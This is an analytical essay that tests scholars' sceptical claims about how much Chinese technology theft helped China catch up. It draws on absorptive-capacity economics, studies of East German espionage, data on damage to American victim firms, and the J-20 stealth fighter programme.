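# Did theft help China catch up? The sceptics' forecast tested against the decade after 2015

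## What did the sceptics predict, and what would prove them wrong?

For decades China has used foreign technology to build up its industry. It has bought machines and licences, formed joint ventures (companies that a foreign and a Chinese firm own together) and hired engineers who once worked for Western firms. It has also engaged in technology theft, which means taking secret technical information without the owner's consent, either by hacking into a network or through an insider who carries the files out. The term excludes purchases, licensing, joint ventures and lawful hiring.

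Most Western specialists agree that China stole technology on a large scale, but they disagree about how much the theft helped. US officials and much of the press have treated a stolen design as something close to a captured capability. Around 2015 several scholars replied that most of a stolen design's value is lost on the way to a finished product. Their position, the deflationary view, is that Chinese technology theft yields much less usable capability than officials and the press claim. The scholars who hold it, the sceptics, also made predictions that can now be checked.

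### The alarm

The sceptics were responding to a phrase used by General Keith Alexander, who ran both the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command and spoke in 2012 of "the greatest transfer of wealth in history". Raw Story's *NSA chief* (2012) reports that Alexander used it that July at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, where he also cited an estimate from the security firm Symantec that theft of intellectual property cost US companies $250 billion a year. In October he applied the phrase directly to stolen intellectual property, as Roulo (2012) reported in *Cybercom Chief*, and he used it again at a Reuters conference in May 2013, according to Carrier Management (2013). After leaving office, Alexander tied it to China by name. Fox Business' *Chinese theft of US intellectual property 'greatest transfer of wealth' in history* put the likely cost at more than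 $400 billion a year.

These figures are estimates of what the victims lost, and none of them measures what any Chinese firm gained. The word "transfer" implies that the two amounts are equal, but a company can lose a contract or a research lead because its designs leaked, even if the thief can't build anything from them.

Scholars raised the alarm too. *Chinese Industrial Espionage* (2013), by Hannas, Mulvenon and Puglisi, described an elaborate Chinese system for spotting foreign technologies, acquiring them by every conceivable means and converting them into weapons and competitive goods. The sceptics largely accepted that China was finding and acquiring these technologies, but doubted its ability to convert them into such products.

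### From acquisition to application

Jon Lindsay, then a research scientist at the University of California, San Diego, made the first widely noticed sceptical case in the journal *International Security* in the winter of 2014/15. Lindsay's summary for policymakers, the Belfer Center's *Exaggerating the Chinese Cyber Threat* (2015), granted that the evidence of aggressive Chinese hacking was strong. But it argued that the hackers' employers collected more than they could read, and that the agencies holding the material were walled off from one another and from the people who might have used it. Lindsay wrote that China struggled to turn even lawfully obtained foreign data into a competitive advantage, "let alone make sense of petabytes of stolen data". Greg Austin, who had written a book on Chinese cyber policy, endorsed Lindsay's conclusions in The Diplomat's *What the US Gets Wrong About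 Chinese Cyberespionage* (2015).

Lindsay and Cheung (2015), in *From Exploitation to Innovation*, divided the conversion of stolen information into competitive products into three steps. The first is acquisition, the theft itself. The second is absorption, in which an institution sorts the stolen material, gets it to engineers who can understand it, and fits it to what they already know. The third is application, in which a firm or an arms maker turns the result into a product that can compete. A loss at any step reduces the value of the earlier steps, so a country can be very good at stealing and still gain little. The friction argument, as it may be called, is that the work needed to turn stolen information into a working product removes most of the information's value.

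This is more a framework than a finding. It identifies where value could be lost, but not how much is lost. Two Italian scholars, writing four years later, gave a reason to expect large losses and to expect them to grow.

### What a blueprint leaves out

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) challenged an old idea in economics and international relations called the "advantage of backwardness". It holds that a country that starts late can copy what the leaders paid to discover, avoid their mistakes and spend the savings on overtaking them. Gilli and Gilli argued that this works only if the imitator can build up the means of using foreign knowledge fairly easily and the knowledge itself can spread. In their view, both conditions held around 1900, but neither now holds for advanced weapons.

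The first condition concerns absorptive capacity, which is the ability of a firm or country to recognise, understand and use outside knowledge. In practice it consists of laboratories, test ranges, machine tools, skilled workers and experience from earlier projects. The second condition depends on the distinction between codified and tacit knowledge. Codified knowledge can be written down in full as a drawing, a formula or a file, while tacit knowledge is the know-how that people and organisations gain by practice and cannot fully write down.

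A bakery shows how codified knowledge, tacit knowledge and absorptive capacity differ. A sourdough recipe is codified knowledge. It gives the weights of flour, water and salt, the oven temperature and the baking time, and anybody can photograph it. The baker's sense of how the dough should feel on a damp day is tacit knowledge, which took thousands of loaves to acquire and which the baker would struggle to explain. The thief's absorptive capacity consists of a decent oven, a live starter and enough baking experience to understand the recipe. A rival baker could therefore do much more with the stolen recipe than someone who has never baked. The value of the same theft depends on the thief, and it can rise as the thief learns.

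The Gillis attribute the change since 1900 to complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands by the 1950s and 300,000 by the 2010s. The F-4 Phantom of 1958 had 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 of 2015 had 5.6 million. Each added part can interfere with the others, and engineers find out how by building prototypes, testing them and starting again. Much of what they learn stays in their heads, spread across very large teams. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, so a spy who recruits one of them gets only a small part of what the team knows.

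Two of the brothers' examples show the conditions separately. The Soviet Union learned from John Walker's spy ring how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but it lacked the absorptive capacity to use the information, because the work required computer-controlled milling machines more accurate than any it had. The second example involves no theft. In the 1990s and again in 2005, the United States tried to remake a material that it had produced in the 1980s for its own nuclear warheads. Few records of the process survived and nearly all the experts had retired or left, so success took ten years and more than $90 million. This is a clear demonstration of the importance of tacit knowledge, since the United States was trying to repeat its own work.

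In *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority* (Gady, 2019), Mauro Gilli lists more practical problems with stolen designs. The designs may be out of date, include instructions that look wrong to an outsider, or omit how to produce a certain material or fit the parts together.

### Battleships and stealth fighters

The Gillis tested the theory by comparing two rising powers. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, which made every other battleship obsolete. Germany had slightly more than a decade of serious experience building warships, and its naval chief, Alfred von Tirpitz, had held back research on the turbines that the new type needed. Germany still matched the design within three to five years. By 1910–11 German firms were making modern turbines, some of them better than the British ones, and Krupp's six-inch armour plate gave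 roughly as much protection as eight inches of British plate. At Jutland in 1916, 2.45 per cent of British shells and 2.3 per cent of German shells hit their targets.

China set out in the late 1990s to build a stealth fighter comparable to the American F-22, and it seemed better placed to catch up than the Kaiser's Germany had been. Its economy grew by 3,092 per cent between 1991 and 2017, against 88 per cent for Germany between 1890 and 1916. Its military spending rose from $23 billion to $228 billion. It also had foreign investment, foreign partners and a large quantity of stolen files. Yet the brothers judged that its J-20 was still inferior to the F-22 twenty years later. They reasoned that if theft and globalisation made copying easy, the effect should have been visible in this case.

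The comparison is good, though less decisive than it looks. Germany in 1906 already had Krupp's steelworks and an outstanding chemical industry, which the Gillis themselves credit for its armour and propellants. By the late 1990s China had built combat aircraft only to Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. Some of the difference in speed may therefore come from where each country began rather than from the complexity of the weapon. The Gillis offer a partial answer, which is that a civilian steel or chemical industry could turn to warships with little trouble in 1906, whereas nothing in a modern civilian economy prepares a firm to make a stealth fighter. They may well be right, but two cases are too few to settle the question. The Chinese case also stops in 2018, with the programme still running, so it can show only that imitation was slow, not where it would end.

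### Four claims

The sceptics' view combines four separate claims: that theft yields little, that copying saves little time or money, that China will stay behind at the top end, and that relying on theft weakens a country's own innovation. Evidence can refute one claim without refuting the others, so each needs its own test.

The sceptics' central claim is that theft yields little. Lindsay and Cheung saw reasons to doubt that Chinese hacking "delivers a meaningful strategic advantage". To refute this, one has to show that a Chinese product would have come years later, or worked noticeably worse, without the stolen files. Its resemblance to an American product is not enough, nor is the discovery of stolen American files on a Chinese server. Engineers' testimony or court records might establish the effect of theft on a single product. For whole industries, the closest evidence would be a comparison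 showing that Chinese firms that received stolen secrets pulled ahead of similar firms that did not.

The sceptics make a stronger and a weaker claim about savings. The journal's summary of Gilli and Gilli says, "Imitation no longer saves time or money", while the article says only that rising powers cannot easily copy their way to military parity "at a fraction of the cost" and in far less time than their rivals needed. Any clear saving would disprove the summary's claim. Disproving the article's claim would take a Chinese system that matched the one it copied after, say, a third of the years or the money. Copying would also have to account for the difference, because lower Chinese wages or a larger production run could make a product cheap without any theft.

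The forecast that China will stay behind at the top end is the easiest to check. Lindsay wrote that absorption is hardest "at the most sophisticated end of the value chain", gave advanced fighter aircraft as the example, and said that the United States dominated it. The same brief's statement that "the United States appears to be gaining an increasing advantage" concerns the balance of cyber power between the two countries, and it is fair to hold Lindsay only to that, though readers have sometimes taken it as a verdict on technology in general. The Gillis made a broader claim about technology. They expected the barriers to making modern weapons to "remain massive, even for the most advanced countries", and thought imitation would probably get harder still as weapons became more autonomous. Chinese equipment at the frontier, meaning the best performance anyone has reached in a field at a given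 time, would count against these forecasts if it were built in quantity and without imported critical parts. The brothers gave no firm date, only "any time soon", which a defender can stretch. But a forecast that could survive any amount of elapsed time would not be worth much, and more than a decade has passed since Lindsay wrote and nearly eight years since the Gillis did.

The sceptics' last claim is that stealing harms the thief. Lindsay and Cheung wrote that overreliance on economic espionage "may become an impediment" to China's industrial ambitions. Pu (2015), whose *Article Review 38* reviewed Lindsay's article, explained that a country that relies on copying may become more dependent on the foreigners it copies. If this is correct, the firms and sectors that stole most should later have invented least. Firms or sectors that stole heavily and then led their fields with original work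 would be evidence against the claim. Evidence that China as a whole became innovative would not count against it, because the warning was about overreliance and China may not have relied too heavily on theft.

### Limits and objections

The sceptics claimed less than their titles suggest. The Gillis wrote, "We are not claiming that China or other countries are destined to fail", and Andrea Gilli told Gady that some countries might catch up with time and effort. Mauro Gilli said of stolen foreign designs that "it's much better to have them" than not. The Gillis' theory is also about weapons. They thought imitation was hard in commerce too, citing the struggles of Google and Microsoft to match Apple's phones and tablets, but harder still for arms. Chinese success in a civilian product is therefore a weaker test of the Gillis' theory than of Lindsay and Cheung's, which covered industrial competition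 in general.

Even so, if the brothers were right, America's military lead might be growing. The Diplomat's *Is China's Path to Military Parity With the US Through Intellectual Property Theft Doomed?* (2019) noted that scholars had long assumed military technology spreads fairly smoothly among great powers, and that much writing on the military balance in East Asia took for granted that the American lead was shrinking.

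Both articles drew replies in *International Security*. Joel Brenner, a former US counterintelligence chief, debated Lindsay there in 2015, and Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to the Gillis in *Correspondence: Military-Technological Imitation and Rising Powers* (2019), where the brothers answered them. Horowitz had earlier warned, in a passage Gilli and Gilli quote, that as armed forces come to depend on the same technology as civilian industry, military technology could become increasingly "lootable" and armies could quickly reverse engineer what others had built. The brothers answered that the hardest parts of a modern weapon, such as stealth and the fusing of data from many sensors, often have no commercial equivalent. They cited Japan, which led the world in much civilian high technology in the 1980s and had collaborated with American arms makers for decades. Its F-2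 fighter was still no better than the American F-16C and cost at least twice as much. This example is strong for aircraft but weaker for equipment whose civilian and military versions are nearly the same.

The objection the Gillis heard most often was that a country with enough political will can find a way to catch up. Mauro Gilli replied that some skills come only with long practice, whatever the budget. His example was China's jet engines, which still blew up on the test stand after China had spent more than $20 billion on them in a decade. His reply explains why there would be a delay but not how long it should last, so a believer in political will could accept it and still expect China to catch up later.

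Critics also argued that the forecast could be right and still not matter. Pu suggested that China might pose problems for the United States without catching up. Gady pointed out that a long-range anti-ship missile costs from a couple of hundred thousand dollars to a little over $1 million, while the aircraft carrier it threatens costs more than $13 billion. Mauro Gilli called the objection valid but noted that China was buying its own carriers, fighters and submarines, which it would be unlikely to do if missiles were enough.

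New technology might make it possible to record know-how that people could not write down. The Gillis doubted that computer-aided design could replace experience, since it had failed to predict a serious fault in the American F/A-18 and then helped little in fixing it. They had the same doubt about artificial intelligence, based on the evidence available in 2018. Andrea Gilli did concede to Gady that 3D printing might make some components easier to reproduce, because it puts technical details into a file and runs on standard machines. That concession limits the friction argument. If the value of a theft depends on how much of the product is in the file, the argument will be strong in some fields and weak in others, and its record with fighter aircraft may not hold elsewhere.

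### The inference to avoid

If China has caught up in some field, that alone does not show that theft helped, because China had other ways to learn. Even the writing that raises the alarm about Chinese theft describes many of them. According to the CIA's review of *Chinese Industrial Espionage*, a large part of the book deals with open channels rather than espionage as such. These include the research centres that multinational companies run in China and the official bodies that broker technology transfer. China's own spending on research could also explain a success.

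The forecast of a lasting American lead could fail without disproving the claim that theft yields little. The Gillis themselves argue that a country catches up by building its industrial base and working through its errors one at a time. If China fielded an engine as good as the best American one after forty years of its own testing, the prediction that it would stay behind would be wrong, but the claim about theft would be unaffected. Evidence against that claim has to show that the theft itself helped China catch up sooner.

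## How can the effect of theft be measured, and what have studies found?

Any estimate of what theft contributed to a Chinese product depends on a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened without the theft. For one product, the same engineers might have worked from a purchased licence, or from their own tests over a longer period. The counterfactual for a whole industry is harder to construct because China was also learning by lawful means and spending more on research, and theft, lawful learning and research could each make the others more useful. This interaction helps explain why people who agree on the facts can disagree about how much theft mattered.

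### Research as a way of learning

Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, who developed the idea of absorptive capacity for individual firms, were not writing about espionage. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, argued that firms do research partly to make discoveries of their own and partly to be able to learn from other people's. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, described a firm that gets technical knowledge from its own research, from competitors' research that leaks out, and from outside the industry, for example from university and government laboratories. In symbols, the model is:

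*z* = *M* + *γ*(*θR* + *T*)

Here *z* is the firm's technical knowledge and *M* is its own research. *R* is the research of all its competitors, *θ* (theta) is the fraction of that research that leaks out, and *T* is the knowledge from outside the industry. The bracket contains all the outside knowledge the firm can reach, and *γ* (gamma), the firm's absorptive capacity, is the fraction of that knowledge it can use. Theft raises *θ* by defeating secrecy, which is one of the things that stop research from leaking.

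Absorptive capacity rises with the firm's own research, so *M* matters both directly and through *γ*. Manufacturing experience and technical training raise it too. A firm that does no research may be unable to use even a great deal of outside knowledge within its reach. How much research it needs depends on how hard the knowledge is to learn. Cohen and Levinthal thought that learning is harder when the material is complex, not written down or meant for somebody else's purposes, and when the field moves fast. Most of these conditions hold for the design of an advanced weapon.

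Absorptive capacity also takes time to build. Each year's learning makes the next year's easier, while a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never be able to re-enter it, which Cohen and Levinthal call "lockout". They doubted that a firm could gain this capacity just by hiring experts, since newcomers need time to learn how the firm works and much of that knowledge is tacit. The "gatekeeper" who brings outside knowledge into a firm also depends on colleagues who know enough to understand it. With stolen files, the gatekeeper may be an intelligence officer who has never designed anything, which is close to the weakness Lindsay described in China's system.

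The evidence for the model is indirect, because nobody can observe *γ*. Cohen and Levinthal reasoned that if firms do research partly to learn, they should do more of it where there is much to learn and learning is hard. They tested this using data from 1975 to 1977 on 1,719 business units in 318 American firms. Research spending did respond more strongly to useful knowledge in the basic sciences than in the applied sciences, which are usually closer to a firm's needs and so easier to use. A later paper, *R&D/Returns Causality*, suggested that more capable firms may earn more from research and therefore do more of it, in which case the research did not create the ability. The same doubt applies to China, whose research spending and success with foreign technology could both have risen because its engineers were getting better for some other reason.

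Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, found a different fault. In the equation, absorptive capacity does not depend on how much outside knowledge there is, so a firm that can use a tenth of a small amount can also use a tenth of an enormous amount. That describes stolen files poorly, since Lindsay argued that China had taken petabytes of data, more than its analysts could read. Leahy and Neary also noted that a firm's own research helps it absorb outside knowledge only when outsiders can use that knowledge but need effort to do so.

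### Why theft has no fixed share

Even if the equation were exactly right, it would not yield a single figure for the contribution of theft. In an invented example, a country's own research rises from 20 to 60 arbitrary units and its absorptive capacity rises from 0.1 to 0.6, while theft expands the pool of outside knowledge within its reach from 100 to 150. The country's knowledge grows from 20 + 0.1 × 100 = 30 units to 60 + 0.6 × 150 = 150, a gain of 120.

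Counting the theft first credits it with 0.1 × 50 = 5 units, because the country could use only a tenth of the stolen material at the start, while counting it last credits it with 0.6 × 50 = 30 units.

| Order of counting | Added by theft | Added by greater ability | Added directly by own research | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft before ability | 5 | 75 | 40 | 120 |
| Theft after ability | 30 | 50 | 40 | 120 |

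So theft accounts for either 4 or 25 per cent of the gain, and both figures are valid. They differ by 25 units, which the country gained only because it had both the stolen material and the new ability to use it. Splitting those units evenly would give theft 17.5 units, but that split would only be a convention. A sceptic who says that China's engineers did the work and an official who says that China stole it could both be describing this example.

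Without theft, but with everything else the same, the country would have ended with 60 + 0.6 × 100 = 120 units instead of 150, or a fifth less. Testing the claim that theft yields little requires this sort of comparison. The result depends on the date. The same theft from the same victim would have been worth 5 units at the beginning and 30 at the end, so the sceptics' claim could have been true of China in 2005 but no longer true in 2020.

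The difficulty is that everything else may not stay the same. If the country had made up for the missing files by raising its own research to 80, it would have reached 140 even with no change in absorptive capacity, and theft would have added only 10. If Leahy and Neary's objection holds and the extra material overwhelms the country's analysts, so that they can use half of the pool rather than 0.6 of it, the gain from theft falls from 30 to 15. But theft might also encourage research. Cohen and Levinthal pointed out that leaks give every firm more to learn, and therefore a reason to do the research that makes learning possible. Economists had previously assumed that leaks discourage research, since a firm earns less from findings that escape. Cohen and Levinthal found that firms in the American chemical and electrical-equipment industries spent more on research, relative to sales, where more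 knowledge leaked. The sceptics' claim that relying on theft weakens a country's own innovation is therefore plausible, but theory alone can't establish it.

Nor will theft go on gaining value for as long as absorptive capacity grows, because the amount left to copy shrinks. Aghion and Jaravel (2015), in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, applied Cohen and Levinthal's idea to whole countries, using a model in which productivity grows through original innovation and through imitation. The part of the growth rate that comes from imitation is

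*m*(1/*a* − 1)

where *m* is the intensity of imitation and *a* is the country's productivity as a fraction of the frontier's. For a country at 20 per cent of the frontier, the bracket equals 4. At 50 per cent it equals 1, and at 80 per cent it is down to 0.25. The same intensity of imitation thus adds sixteen times as much growth at the start of that journey as near its end. Set against this is the growth in the ability to imitate, which raises *m*. If both forces are at work, theft is probably worth most somewhere in the middle of a country's rise, when its engineers can understand what they are given and still have a lot to learn from it.

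### What to look for in a product

No formula can divide the credit for China's progress among theft, domestic investment and better use of lawfully obtained foreign knowledge. The practical evidence therefore comes from the history and details of particular products, where each of the three should leave somewhat different traces.

Timing is the simplest test. If stolen files mattered, the work should have sped up noticeably after they arrived. A theft cannot explain a prototype that was already running, though it might explain later versions. Steady progress before and after points to domestic investment, and a jump that follows a licence or a large purchase points to lawful transfer. Timing can mislead, however, because governments steal for programmes they have already decided to fund, so a theft and a breakthrough may both result from that decision.

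The more arbitrary a feature shared by two designs is, the stronger the evidence of theft. Two aircraft that must hide from the same radars will tend to have similar outlines, whoever designed them. Independent programmers are much less likely to make the same spelling mistake in the same line of code. Even then, an investigator has to rule out a licence or a common supplier, either of which would explain the similarity without theft.

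The parts of a product that lag behind the foreign original may be the most informative about the effect of theft. Files contain knowledge that has been written down, so theft should speed up progress on shapes, layouts and software, but not on things that depend on practice, such as special materials or reliable manufacturing. A product with an advanced design and a poor engine fits that pattern. If the hard-to-copy parts improve as fast as the rest, the makers have been acquiring tacit knowledge, through long practice at home or by working with foreigners.

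The relevant cost is that of development, which should be lower for a firm that copied than for the firm it copied from. A low selling price is weak evidence of a low development cost. A firm with a large research budget may still have stolen knowledge, because absorbing it is expensive.

The last trace is performance better than anything that existed to steal. A firm can catch up with its victim through theft, but it must make any further progress itself. Such performance is strong evidence against the claim that China will stay behind at the top end. It is weaker evidence about whether theft helped earlier, because a firm that stole in the early stages may overtake its rivals sooner.

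### East Germany's spies

The best-known attempt to measure what a whole economy gained from theft is *Industrial espionage and productivity* (2020), by Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson. They used records of the information East German informants sent home between 1970 and 1989, matched it to industries, and compared it with the productivity gap between West and East Germany in each one. The espionage narrowed the gap, and the benefit was greatest in industries that were already closer to the West German level. Kao and Tadepalli, in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (2026), summarise the case by saying that East Germany kept pace with West Germany's industrial development through espionage.

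This is evidence against the claim that theft yields little, and the pattern across industries fits Cohen and Levinthal's model. But Glitz and Meyersson also found that spying displaced some of East Germany's own research. The sceptics' warning about reliance on theft looks right on that point, and some of the measured gain was offset by the loss of discoveries that East German laboratories would otherwise have made.

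East Germany was also unusually well placed to benefit from theft. Its engineers shared a language and part of an industrial tradition with their victims, which should have made it easier to absorb what they stole. Cold War export controls also blocked many of the lawful alternatives. Stolen documents were harder for China to use, but it could buy, license or openly learn much of what East Germany had to steal. Theft may therefore have added less for China, even if China gained much more from foreign knowledge overall.

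### What American victims lost

Economists who study Chinese theft have had to start with the victims, because nobody outside China has a record of what the thieves received. *Corporate Espionage and Innovation* (Filippo Curti and colleagues, 2024) uses 52 incidents to study how innovation at the victim firms changed afterwards. *The Value of Trade Secrets* (Alexander Michaelides and colleagues, 2024) uses 72 incidents and the victims' market value to estimate what the stolen secrets were worth. The study by Andrew Kao of Harvard and Karthik Tadepalli of Berkeley covers more cases and more kinds of damage.

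Kao and Tadepalli collected 164 publicly known attempts to steal secrets from American firms, using court filings, Justice Department announcements, lists compiled by researchers and journalists, and their own search of the news. They attributed 129 of the attempts to China. The secrets reached a recipient in 126 of the 164 cases. Their count leaves out forced technology transfer and stolen customer data but includes business secrets, such as the pricing plans that an employee of Orbit Irrigation, an American sprinkler maker, gave to a Chinese competitor, which used them to undercut Orbit. The thieves tended to choose leading firms. More than half of the victims that Kao and Tadepalli could rank were among the three largest listed companies in their narrowly defined industry. Semiconductor makers were the most frequent target.

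Kao and Tadepalli estimated the damage by comparing each listed victim, before and after the theft began, with untargeted firms in the same industry and years. Within five years, the victims' revenue was about 40 per cent lower than expected from this comparison. Research spending fell by a similar amount, though more slowly and less consistently. The victims also lost roughly 20 to 30 per cent of their market value in the two years after a theft began. Half of the thefts took more than 2.2 years to become public, so investors were mostly reacting to something other than news of the theft.

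Leading companies often decline for reasons unrelated to spying, and failed thefts offer a way to check for this. In one such case, David Lee, a technical director at the American paint company Valspar, downloaded its secrets before leaving for a job with a Japanese rival in Shanghai, but the authorities arrested him before any secrets reached the rival. If spies simply chose firms that were about to decline, revenue should have fallen after failed thefts as well as successful ones. Averaged over all the years after a successful theft began, revenue was about 24 per cent lower. After a failed theft it was about 5 per cent lower, a difference from zero that could easily be chance. The contrast between the two groups is statistically strong for revenue but not for research spending, so the finding that theft cuts the victim's research is much less secure than the finding that it cuts sales.

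The comparison assumes that the successful and failed thefts struck similar companies. Kao and Tadepalli found no significant differences between the two groups beforehand, but they acknowledge that a badly run firm might be both easier to rob and more likely to decline. The way cases come to light may also skew the sample. A failed theft usually becomes known because somebody caught the thief. A successful one may become known because the victim noticed a competitor taking its customers, so a successful theft that did no damage may never surface. If so, the successful cases in the sample are the more harmful ones, and 40 per cent overstates the damage from a typical theft. The total damage could still exceed what Kao and Tadepalli measured, since nobody can count the thefts that remain secret.

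The losses occurred almost entirely in cases where victims had claimed unusually large damages in court, and they were greatest in industries that spend relatively little on research. Kao and Tadepalli favour the explanation that such industries depend on a few established technologies, so losing one is serious, whereas technology stolen in a fast-moving industry would soon have been obsolete anyway. They note that firms in low-research industries may also have thinner profits or be less able to invent a replacement.

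### What China gained

A victim's loss does not measure the thief's gain, for which there is less evidence. Kao and Tadepalli could identify a publicly traded suspect company in only 27 cases, because many of the thieves meant to start a business or supply a small one with what they stole, and in other cases the recipient was a university or a government agency. Kao and Tadepalli therefore used trade statistics to study the 129 attempts linked to China, 103 of which succeeded. They compared changes in each country's exports of the kinds of goods that the targeted industries make with changes in its exports of closely related goods.

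*Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* estimates that American exports were about 40 per cent lower ten years after the first successful theft in a sector. An earlier draft, dated December (Kao and Tadepalli, 2025), put the fall at 60 per cent. Chinese exports fell at first and then recovered, with no net rise in either version. World exports in the targeted sectors fell by about 10 per cent, so Chinese sellers had not simply taken over the Americans' foreign customers.

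Failed thefts are a less useful comparison for China than for the United States. American exports did not fall in sectors where the attempt failed, which supports the estimate for the United States. But Chinese exports rose in those sectors, even though China had obtained no secrets. China was evidently expanding in the industries it tried to steal from, and would have expanded without the theft. Compared with that rising trend, the flat exports after successful thefts look like a loss for China. This is weak evidence that theft reduced Chinese exports, because only 26 of the Chinese attempts failed and about a third of the product categories in the failed group also appear in the successful one. The safer conclusion is that the trade figures show no sign of a gain. The rise after failed thefts also shows how timing can mislead, since a researcher who knew about an attempt but not its outcome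 could have attributed that growth to espionage.

The largest gap in these figures is that they leave out sales within China. If a Chinese firm used stolen technology to make something that the country had previously imported, the benefit would appear in those sales, so Kao and Tadepalli say that their measure may understate China's gain. Their data offer weak evidence of this. The victims' exports to China were about 60 per cent lower after five years, but their sales inside the United States fell by about as much. The figures would also miss military benefits, since a better missile may never be exported. Of the industries that the thieves targeted, 88 per cent make goods with both civilian and military uses, against 47 per cent of industries in general.

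Theft might also have hurt China if the victims had responded by cutting off its legal access to foreign knowledge. Kao and Tadepalli found little sign of this. Companies that had lost secrets kept patenting with inventors in China and hiring Chinese science and engineering graduates at about the same rate relative to their size. They also stayed in the Chinese market. The study does not cover the controls that governments later imposed.

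The study found no net rise in Chinese exports in the ten years after the first successful theft in a sector, which supports the sceptics on whether China benefited. This evidence is limited to what trade figures can detect, and one would want a comparable study of sales inside China before relying on it heavily.

The victims' losses are harder for the sceptics to explain. Revenue fell after successful thefts but not after failed ones, which suggests that somebody used the information. If stolen information took so much work to use that it lost most of its value, victims should have lost little whether or not the files were delivered. Some of the use may have needed no engineering skill. A competitor can use a stolen price list the next morning, as Orbit's did, and the results do not separate business secrets from technical ones. But price lists are unlikely to explain all the losses, since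 most of the secrets in such cases are technological.

It is also unclear where the victims' revenue went. Neither American competitors nor Chinese exporters gained noticeably. Sales inside China could explain part of the loss, and falling prices another part, since cheap copies would reduce the value of everyone's exports even if customers bought as many goods as before. However, the victims' profit margins showed no clear drop. The study is therefore better evidence that theft hurts companies than of how it does so.

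The concentration of damage in low-research industries suggests that the sceptics and their critics may have had different industries in mind. A stolen paint formula or plastics process can stay valuable for years, and a competent chemical company may be able to use it with modest effort. In a field where the leaders replace their designs every few years, a thief who needs five years to master a stolen design ends up with an outdated product. The friction argument would then be stronger at the technological frontier, where the sceptics found their main examples, than in mature industries, where a late copy can still sell.

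## Did stolen designs give China its stealth fighters?

A stealth aircraft is hard to detect by radar. Its designers shape it to reflect radar waves away from the receiver, coat it with material that absorbs some of the rest, and hide the heat of its engines. The American F-22, which entered service in 2005, also had engines that could sustain supersonic speed without afterburners (supercruise) and computers that merged the readings of many sensors into one picture. Analysts call such aircraft fifth-generation fighters. China has two types, the J-20, made in Chengdu, and the smaller J-35, made in Shenyang.

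Gilli and Gilli used the J-20 to test whether theft makes copying easy. Their evidence stopped in 2018, when China had only a few dozen of the aircraft. Eight more years of production make it possible to check their findings one at a time. Outsiders can count J-20s fairly well, but they know much less about how hard the aircraft is to detect.

### What China obtained

The best evidence of theft comes from a criminal case. Su Bin, a Chinese businessman in the aerospace trade, pleaded guilty in March 2016 to conspiring with two people in China to break into the networks of American defence contractors, including Boeing, and export what they found. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors’ Systems Sentenced* describes how the scheme worked between October 2008 and March 2014. A hacker broke into networks and emailed Su lists of their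 folders. Su chose which files to steal and translated some of them into Chinese. Su and his co-conspirators, whom prosecutors identified as Chinese military officers, then wrote reports on the material for an office of the Chinese army's General Staff. A judge sentenced Su to 46 months in prison.

Segal's *After Chinese National Pleads Guilty* reports the theft of about 630,000 Boeing files on the C-17, a large military transport, and of data on the F-22 and F-35 fighters. The stolen material included detailed drawings and measurements of wings and fuselages.

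Lindsay's doubt that anyone could read all the stolen data applies less here, because someone who knew the aircraft business chose the files before the hackers took them. The plea doesn't establish what Chinese engineers did with them. Su also wanted to make money, so the reports on the files' value may have been written partly to sell them.

The evidence for the largest thefts is weaker. Gilli and Gilli write that Chinese hackers entered Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and accessed about fifty terabytes of data, including designs and blueprints of American stealth fighters. That figure has not been tested in court, as the facts of Su's case were. The volume is also a poor guide to the data's value, since a terabyte of maintenance records could help a designer less than a few pages of test results.

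China also obtained the wreck of an F-117, an early American stealth aircraft that came down in Serbia in 1999. Examining a wreck isn't technology theft in the sense used here, but the wreck gave Chinese engineers physical materials and joints to study, which files can't provide.

*US F-35 supply-chain leaks aiding and abetting China's rival J-35* (Honrada, 2026) describes press reports that China obtained an F-35 canopy and weapons-bay doors. Congressional committees opened inquiries in September 2026. In November the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government, found that the F-35 programme did not know the status of more than a million lost parts. If the press reports are right, the canopy and doors could help China with future coatings and edges, but it obtained them too late to explain the aircraft it was already producing.

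### Shape and stealth

Gilli and Gilli concluded that China had not managed to copy American stealth in full, even though the J-20 looks enough like the F-22 that many observers took it for a copy. They pointed to features on the J-20's sides and rear that made it easier to detect by radar and by heat. They also pointed to its canards, small wings ahead of the main wings that help to stabilise an aircraft. Canards increase the radar echo from the front, and the F-22 has none. They thought China had been forced into long experiments of its own, and that the J-20's weaknesses would last because later changes can improve a poor basic design only a little.

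In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), the Gillis suggested that China might have added canards because its flight-control software was not good enough to keep the aircraft stable without them. Stealthy shapes fly badly, and only software that makes constant small corrections keeps them under control. The F-117 could not even taxi straight without such software.

Robert Farley objected that China was at least ahead of every country except the United States. The brothers replied that second place may be worth little in stealth, because radars keep improving and a couple of imperfectly tightened fasteners can make an aircraft detectable. That is a fair point about combat against American aircraft, but it makes the forecast harder to check, because nobody outside a few governments can tell whether Chinese factories have reached the necessary precision.

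The upgraded J-20A still has canards. It made its first airshow flight on 4 December 2026, in a rehearsal at Zhuhai. *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut* (Newdick, 2026) lists a slightly raised cockpit area, a deeper spine and changes around the nose and engine intakes. Suggestions that it has better radar-absorbing coatings are based largely on photographs of prototypes in darker paint, and the aircraft at Zhuhai had the old finish.

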